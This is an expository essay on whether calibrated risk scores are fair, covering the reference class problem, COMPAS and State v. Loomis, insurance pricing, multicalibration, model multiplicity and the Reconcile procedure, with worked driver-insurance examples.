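### Whether equal scores mean the same thing

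The philosopher Brian Hedden surveyed eleven statistical criteria in 2021 and argued that none is necessary for fairness, except perhaps calibration within groups. He reasons that if black and white defendants who score 8 reoffend at different rates, the score supports different conclusions about them, which seems to amount to treating people differently because of their race. If the score is calibrated within both groups, an 8 is the same evidence about a defendant of either race.

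In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that people expect ordinary decisions to be calibrated. He imagines 500 men and 500 women applying for a job. Past discrimination has kept women from gaining experience, so 180 of the men are qualified but only 20 of the women. A hiring committee judges 90 per cent of the qualified and 90 per cent of the unqualified correctly, whatever their sex. It approves 194 men, of whom 162 are qualified, and 66 women, of whom 18 are. An approved man therefore has an 84 per cent chance of being qualified and an approved woman 27 per cent, but few people would accuse this committee of bias against men. This is a good example against the view that every fair judgement must be calibrated. It has less force if a risk score, unlike a committee's yes or no, is meant to be read as a probability.

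Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, criticises the inference from claims about a group to claims about a person. People belong to many groups, so a score that is calibrated in some of them faces the reference class problem. In her example, a score of 8 stands for 80 per cent, and people with that score fall into eight groups of equal size.

| Outcome among people who score 8 | Men | Women | Both |
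|---|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| All | 92.5% | 67.5% | 80% |

The score is calibrated by race, by age, and by race and age together, but not by sex. Emily is white, 20 years old and has a score of 8. That score corresponds to 80 per cent among white people, 80 per cent among 20-year-olds, 67.5 per cent among women, 65 per cent among white women of both ages and 70 per cent among young white women, so the estimate does not move steadily in one direction as the class narrows. Anyone who says that Emily's 8 means the same as a black man's 8 because the score is calibrated by race is assuming that race is the right reference class for both of them. Hu finds no argument for that assumption, and the table shows how easily it can be wrong.

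She adds that only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every group, since one can always form a group from the people a score gets wrong. But a group defined by its members' outcomes, like Thorn's dachshunds that died before twelve, is useless for prediction. If groups may be defined only by recorded traits, an imperfect score can be calibrated in every group by giving each of the eight groups its own frequency. Emily would then score 7, but a judge who learned that she had a disability, which the table does not record, would have to ask again which class she belonged in.

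Hu also argues that solving the reference class problem would make calibration redundant, because anyone who knew the right class for Emily could look up its frequency. This is true of a judge who has the frequencies for every class, but a judge who sees only the score could still use an auditor's finding that it overestimates women's risk.

### Groups, individuals and sex

A defender of calibration might say that it is a claim only about groups, for example that women who score 8 reoffend on average as often as men with the same score. Hu accepts that such statements can be true but thinks they offer little to the person scored, because judges sentence individuals. A county that released everyone who scores below 5, however, could use the averages to forecast how many would reoffend, much as an insurer forecasts claims.

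Hu discusses the philosopher Benjamin Eva's example of a program that could be fair to groups but unfair to some of their members. The program scores drivers by credit rating alone. Old drivers have an accident rate of 2.5 per cent if their credit is good and 5 per cent if it is bad, while young drivers have a rate of 3.75 per cent whatever their credit. Old drivers with good credit therefore get the same score as riskier young drivers, and old drivers with bad credit get the same score as safer young drivers. Eva thinks the program is fair to both age groups because these discrepancies cancel out. Hu answers that this is no consolation to an old driver with good credit. She also thinks it unfair to divide young drivers by credit rating, which does not predict their accident risk.

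Hedden himself means something between fairness to individuals and fairness to groups, namely that nobody should be treated unfairly because they belong to a group. Hu replies that a judge who acts on Emily's score alone does not treat her as a woman any more than as a white woman or a 20-year-old. The statistics can show that scores are too high for women on average, but not that Emily's is too high because she is a woman. Hu allows that other facts may sometimes support such a claim, for instance when a group is so small that a model has mostly learned patterns from other people.

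ProPublica found that 47.5 per cent of the women COMPAS rated high risk in Broward County reoffended within two years, against 61.2 per cent of the men. The high-risk rating covered scores from 8 to 10, so some of the gap may come from men scoring 10 more often. But Corbett-Davies and Goel give a reason to expect a gap at equal scores too. Women are typically less likely than men with similar criminal histories to commit a violent crime later, so a score that ignores sex tends to overstate their risk. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, which Broward County did not use. Some places, including Wisconsin, adopted sex-specific tools to avoid overstating women's risk.

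Hu allows that calibration may matter for fairness between groups, that auditors may be able to use it to look for other kinds of unfairness, and that somebody may find a better argument for it. Her objection does not favor the rival criteria, because the groups Emily belongs to differ in their false positive rates as well as in their frequencies.

### State v. Loomis

The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the use of sex and group data in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis was charged with driving a stolen vehicle and fleeing from the police. ProPublica reports that the sentencing judge cited his high-risk COMPAS assessment and sentenced him to eight years and six months. Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process, partly because it took account of his sex and partly because it described groups rather than him as an individual.

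The court upheld the sentence. It accepted the use of sex because it made the scores more accurate, a justification that had failed in *Manhart*. It partly agreed with Loomis about group data, saying that COMPAS identifies groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual. It required presentence reports containing the scores to warn judges of this. Judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison an offender or for how long, but they may use it in assessing whether he can live safely under supervision in the community, though a judge would probably struggle to keep those questions apart.

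An earlier Wisconsin case suggests how much a score can affect a sentence. Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, and his lawyer had agreed to a plea deal in which the prosecutor recommended a year in county jail. The judge looked at his COMPAS scores, rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison. After the program's co-creator testified that he had not designed it for sentencing, the judge reduced the term to 18 months, which he said he would probably have given without the scores.

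### Calibration and solidarity in insurance

Fröhlich and Williamson (2023), in *Insights From Insurance for Fair Machine Learning*, match actuarial fairness with calibration. Prices that equal each class's expected loss are calibrated for those classes, so all four ways of pricing the 400 drivers are calibrated for the classes they use.

A bank can discriminate by race even if its risk scores are calibrated. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to lend less to minority applicants, so it ignores income and credit history and scores people only by neighbourhood. If majority and minority applicants default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated by race. The bank still denies loans to creditworthy minority applicants who live in neighbourhoods with high default rates.

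Fröhlich and Williamson match solidarity with a criterion called independence, which requires scores to have the same distribution in every group. Equal averages are not enough. If half of one group pays 50 and the other half pays 150, while everyone in another group pays 100, the averages are equal but the distributions differ. Independence conflicts with calibration more than equal error rates do. Calibrated scores average to the base rate in each group, so groups with different base rates cannot have the same distribution of scores, even when prediction is perfect.

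Fröhlich and Williamson see the choice between the two criteria as a decision about what people should be held responsible for. Under calibration people are responsible for their risk, while under independence they are relieved of some of that responsibility. They suggest that an insurer or a modeller first decide which traits people should pay for. Among people who are alike in those traits, the price should then be independent of the traits nobody should have to pay for.

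Both criteria depend on the choice of groups, and a single tariff can satisfy each of them for a different grouping. When the insurer prices the 400 drivers by age, each young driver pays 150 and each old driver pays 70, and these prices are calibrated by age. City and country each have 100 young and 100 old drivers, so the distribution of prices is the same in both places. Each place pays 22,000 in total, but city drivers claim 30,000 and country drivers claim 14,000. The tariff is therefore actuarially fair between young and old, while country drivers subsidize city drivers, as in a system of solidarity.

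## Fitting predictions to many classes at once

A tariff can match the claims of young and old drivers and still be wrong for city and country drivers. Computer scientists have found ways to fit one set of predictions to thousands of overlapping groups, and some think this removes much of the reference class problem. Some sociologists doubt that modern scores use groups at all.

### Classes and attribute-based scores

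Greta Krippner and Daniel Hirschman argued in 2022 that insurers and lenders sort people differently. Insurers use tables that group customers who share a few traits into cells. One American car insurance table of the 1970s had 161 cells, including one for unmarried women of 20 with driver training who drove for pleasure or on a farm. Lenders use scorecards that add up points for each attribute, so two applicants with the same total may have little else in common. Krippner and Hirschman thought this difference mattered politically, because people who share a cell can more easily organise against the price they are charged.

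In *Comment and Reply*, a 2025 exchange, Rogers Brubaker regards scoring as an alternative to classification. Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy answer that classes and attributes are two views of the same data. They fit a regression to a table of car accidents by sex, location and seat-belt use. The results can be read as an injury rate for each of the eight cells, such as 23 per cent for rural women without seat belts, or as a personal score for each driver. Krippner and Hirschman accept the mathematics but reply that custom and regulation still tie insurers to classes, which machine learning has mostly divided more finely.

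Suppose the motor insurer gives every driver 3 points, adds 8 for being young and 8 for living in the city, and reads the total as claims per 100 drivers. A young country driver gets 11 points, although her group makes 10 claims per 100 drivers. Nobody assigned her to a class, but the scorecard assumes that youth adds as much risk in the country as in the city, so her score depends partly on what happened to city drivers. The computer scientist Aaron Roth and the philosopher Alexander Tolbert made the general point in 2025 that training a model amounts to finding groupings automatically, so it does not avoid the reference class problem.

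### Multicalibration

A model is multicalibrated if its predictions approximately match the observed frequencies in every one of a large collection of overlapping classes. A class may be a group such as city drivers, everyone who receives a prediction of 0.2, or city drivers who receive that prediction. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proves that such a model exists for any collection of large classes. The model needs to be only slightly more complex than the rules that define the classes.

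To build one, the modeller looks for a class in which the average prediction differs from the observed rate, adds the difference to the prediction for everyone in that class, and repeats. Starting from a single pool, the insurer needs four corrections to match the rates for young, old, city and country drivers.

| Step | Young, city | Young, country | Old, city | Old, country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
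| One pool | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Add 0.04 for the young | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Subtract 0.04 for the old | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Add 0.04 for the city | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Subtract 0.04 for the country | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Observed rate | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The result is the same as the scorecard's. Each correction also makes the predictions more accurate. If a claim counts as 1 and no claim as 0, the squared error is the average of (outcome − prediction)². When a class contains a share μ of all people and its average prediction is off by Δ, correcting it lowers the squared error by exactly μΔ². Here each step lowers the error by 0.5 × 0.04², or 0.0008, and the error cannot fall below zero, so the corrections must end.

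The amount of data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of classes, so going from a thousand classes to a million only doubles that factor. But the amount also grows as the smallest class gets smaller, which is the trade-off Venn's statistician faced.

### Model multiplicity

Even a long list of classes does not settle every prediction. Consider two other models of the same drivers.

| | Young, city | Young, country | Old, city | Old, country |
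|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Model 2 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Both sets of predictions match the observed rates of 0.15 for young drivers and for city drivers, and 0.07 for old drivers and for country drivers. Yet they differ by 0.10 for every driver, and a young country driver would pay 20 under one and 120 under the other.

Several models can fit the data equally well but disagree about many individuals, which is called model multiplicity. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (Chang, Diana and Tolbert, 2024) describes a medical case with similar consequences. Doctors recommend aspirin to people at high risk of heart disease, and three validated scores estimate that risk from similar factors but different data. For at least 60 per cent of the patients who might receive aspirin, the advice depended on which score the doctor used.

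*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) traces multiplicity to how people train models. A modeller usually searches within one family, such as decision trees of limited depth, and several models in that family may tie for the lowest error. A better model may exist outside the family.

### Individual predictions and prediction at scale

Roth and Tolbert divide the reference class problem in two. The individual problem concerns one prediction about one person, and they accept that data cannot solve it. The problem at scale arises when two models are consistent with every class anyone has checked but often give substantially different predictions. Roth and Tolbert argue that the arbitrariness of individual predictions cannot add up over thousands of people, because the people on whom the models disagree are themselves a class, and if there are many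 of them, somebody can measure how often the outcome occurs among them.

Model 1 gives higher predictions than model 2 for young city and old country drivers. For these 200 people combined, model 1 predicts a rate of 0.20 and model 2 a rate of 0.10. Because the predictions differ by 0.10, at least one model must be wrong by 0.05 or more, whatever the observed rate. The observed rate is 0.12, so the insurer subtracts 0.08 from model 1's predictions for both groups, which lowers them to 0.20 and 0.04. For the other two groups, model 1 predicts 0.02 and the observed rate is 0.10, so the insurer adds 0.08. Model 1 now matches the observed rate in all four groups, and model 2 is within 0.02 of it in each.

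The fit is exact because, in these invented numbers, model 1 was off by the same amount in both groups of each pair. The insurer could also have found the error without a second model, by checking the drivers model 1 scored at 0.02 and seeing that they claim at a rate of 0.10. Comparing models is more useful when each one passes such checks on its own scores, as the tariffs by age and by place both do.

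Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein call the general procedure Reconcile. Two models disagree about a person if their predictions differ by more than ε, and the procedure stops when they disagree about less than a share α of people. If the models start with squared errors B₁ and B₂, then

number of corrections ≤ 16(B₁ + B₂) / (αε²).

The proof follows the driver example. Suppose the models' predictions differ by more than ε for at least a share α of people. Split these people into two classes by which model predicts the higher risk, and at least one class contains a share of α/2 or more. The models' average predictions for that class differ by more than ε, so at least one model's average is off from the observed rate by ε/2 or more. Correcting that model's predictions for the class lowers its squared error by at least (α/2)(ε/2)², or αε²/8. The proof rounds the corrections to a grid to handle finite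 samples, which can remove up to half of that improvement.

Roth and Tolbert give an example in which two models have squared errors of at most 0.1 and must agree within 0.05 on 95 per cent of people, with 95 per cent confidence. Reaching that agreement takes about 800 corrections and 34,000 data points. These figures omit constants, and with the constants in the formula above the limit on corrections would be 25,600. Neither requirement depends on how many traits the insurer records or how complicated the models are, but the data must not have been used to train either model.

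Roth and colleagues also propose that a model's owner set aside data for checking challenges from outsiders. Anyone could name a group for which the predictions seem wrong, and the owner would have to correct them if the group and the average error were both large enough. In insurance, this would let customers or a regulator propose reference classes that the insurer had not considered.

### Experiments with Reconcile

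Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) ran the first experiments with Reconcile in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, using five datasets that included the COMPAS data. They built pairs of models with similar squared errors whose predictions differed by more than 0.2 for at least 5 per cent of people. In 4,517 runs, Reconcile always finished within seven rounds, although the theoretical limit averaged about 2,800. It did not make the models less accurate, and it nearly always reduced disagreement to zero. However, because only differences above 0.2 count as disagreement, two models still count as agreeing if one gives a defendant a 30 per cent chance of rearrest and the other 49 per cent.

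With more than two models, someone has to choose the order in which to reconcile them, and the order affects the result. On one dataset, Behzad and colleagues got a final squared error of 0.155 with one order and 0.146 with another. On the COMPAS data, the disagreement left among the models, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, could differ by more than 0.1 between orders. The predictions therefore still depend partly on an arbitrary choice that has nothing to do with the people being scored. Reconcile is also not always the most accurate way to combine models, since averaging their predictions sometimes gave a lower squared error.

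### Small classes, missing traits and unrepresentative data

The guarantees weaken quickly as classes get smaller. After Reconcile, the two models' average predictions for a class that makes up a share μ of the population can differ by at most α/μ + ε. If the tolerances α and ε are both 0.05, this limit is 0.15 for a class containing half the population. For a class containing a twentieth of the population, the limit is 1.05, which is no constraint because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

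Behzad and colleagues prove that if one model is accurate for a minority group, reconciling it with a worse model makes the worse one nearly as accurate for that group, provided the group makes up at least √(4ε + 3α) of the population. That threshold is 59 per cent when both tolerances, ε and α, are 0.05, and 97 per cent at the tolerances used in their experiments, so in either case the theorem covers no minority. The experimental results are more encouraging. When they replaced one model's predictions for the second-largest racial group with random numbers, Reconcile made that model almost as accurate as the other.

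Chance also matters more in small classes. For the 200 drivers in the first comparison, model 1 predicted 40 claims and model 2 predicted 20. The actual count was 24, about three standard deviations from model 1's prediction but only about one from model 2's, so one year of records is good evidence against model 1 and almost none against model 2.

Unrecorded traits cause a different problem. Two models that use only age and place can both predict a claim rate of 0.10 for all young country drivers, even if the night drivers among them claim at 0.16 and the rest at 0.04. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein reply that anyone who thinks a trait matters can add it to the records without increasing the amount of data Reconcile needs. That is a good answer if the insurer can observe night driving and legally use it, but otherwise the models never produce the disagreement that would expose the error.

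Agreement on 95 per cent of a sample also does not guarantee agreement on 95 per cent of the population. Suppose elderly rural drivers make up 4 per cent of an insurer's records but a quarter of the people it now wants to cover. Two models could disagree about all of these drivers and still reach 95 per cent agreement on the records. Both parties must also accept the recorded outcomes, so agreement between two models of rearrest would not correct any bias in the arrest records.

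### Agreement without truth

Reconcile never changes predictions on which the models agree from the start. Suppose one insurer prices by age and another by place. They disagree about young country drivers and old city drivers, and with a small enough tolerance Reconcile moves both insurers' predictions for these groups to the observed rate of 0.10. But it leaves errors in the other two groups, because both insurers predict 0.15 for young city drivers, whose observed rate is 0.20, and 0.07 for old country drivers, whose observed rate is 0.04. The reconciled prices are 150, 100, 100 and 70. Their mean squared error is 850, half that of either original tariff, but they bring in only 42,000 against claims of 44,000. The insurers can correct the remaining errors by continuing to check the original classes, as Roth and Tolbert's version of the procedure allows. For example, the reconciled predictions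 for young drivers average 0.125, while the observed rate is 0.15. Repeated corrections would lead to the observed rates for all four groups.

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein imagine a world in which each day has a one-half chance of rain, and another in which God decided before time began which half of the days would be wet. Records of rain could look the same in both, so more checking cannot remove every doubt. They conclude that their method secures agreement without guaranteeing truth, though each correction moves the predictions closer to the truth on average.

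### What remains for the individual

A philosopher asked Roth and his co-authors about Kasey, who belongs to the 1 per cent of people for whom two reconciled models still give different predictions. They answered that they can say nothing about Kasey's true probability, but that few people are like him. A panel of experts could therefore review each such case, or the decision-maker could use the prediction that favours the person. The second option might cost an insurer little. If two models' prices differ by 50 for 5 per cent of customers, always charging the lower price costs at most 2.50 per customer, averaged over all customers. Both options are less helpful to someone whose risk the two models get wrong in the same way, because nothing marks that person's case for review.

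Hu argues that calibration within groups does not fix what a score means for one person, and she extends this objection to multicalibration and Reconcile. She says that covering more classes may make predictions more accurate, but equal scores still need not mean the same thing for each person unless somebody has solved the reference class problem. For example, the corrected model 1 gives 0.10 to both young country drivers and old city drivers. If night driving affects risk among the young country drivers but not among the old city drivers, learning that a driver works nights should change the estimate only for a young country driver, although both groups have the same score. Roth and Tolbert do not deny this, since they leave the individual problem unsolved. Hu's objection is therefore a reason not to treat agreement between models as proof that each person's score is fair, but it does not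 refute their theorem.

Even without an answer to Hu, an insurer has a use for calibration. Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2026), in *Three Types of Calibration using Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*, distinguish two reasons for wanting it. The first is that outcomes should confirm the forecasts. The second, which they base on actuarial fairness, is that people who act on forecasts should be able to estimate their losses precisely, as an insurer must.

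The statistician Philip Dawid came closer than anyone to deriving individual risks from group frequencies. In *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (1985), he proved that two forecasters must agree in the long run if both are calibrated on every subset of cases that a computer program could pick out in advance. Chang and colleagues treat this as a solution to the reference class problem. But the result requires an infinite sequence of outcomes, and the values the forecasters agree on depend on the information they use.

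Dawid returned to the question in *On Individual Risk* (2014) and found no fully satisfactory way to get from group frequencies to one person's risk. The reverse approach starts with individual risks and requires them to match group frequencies. This gives essentially unique values, but they depend on the information chosen, and usually no computer can calculate them. For example, an insurer that knows a young rural driver's age and address may correctly put her chance of a claim at 0.10, while a rival with a tracking device in her car may correctly put it at 0.16.
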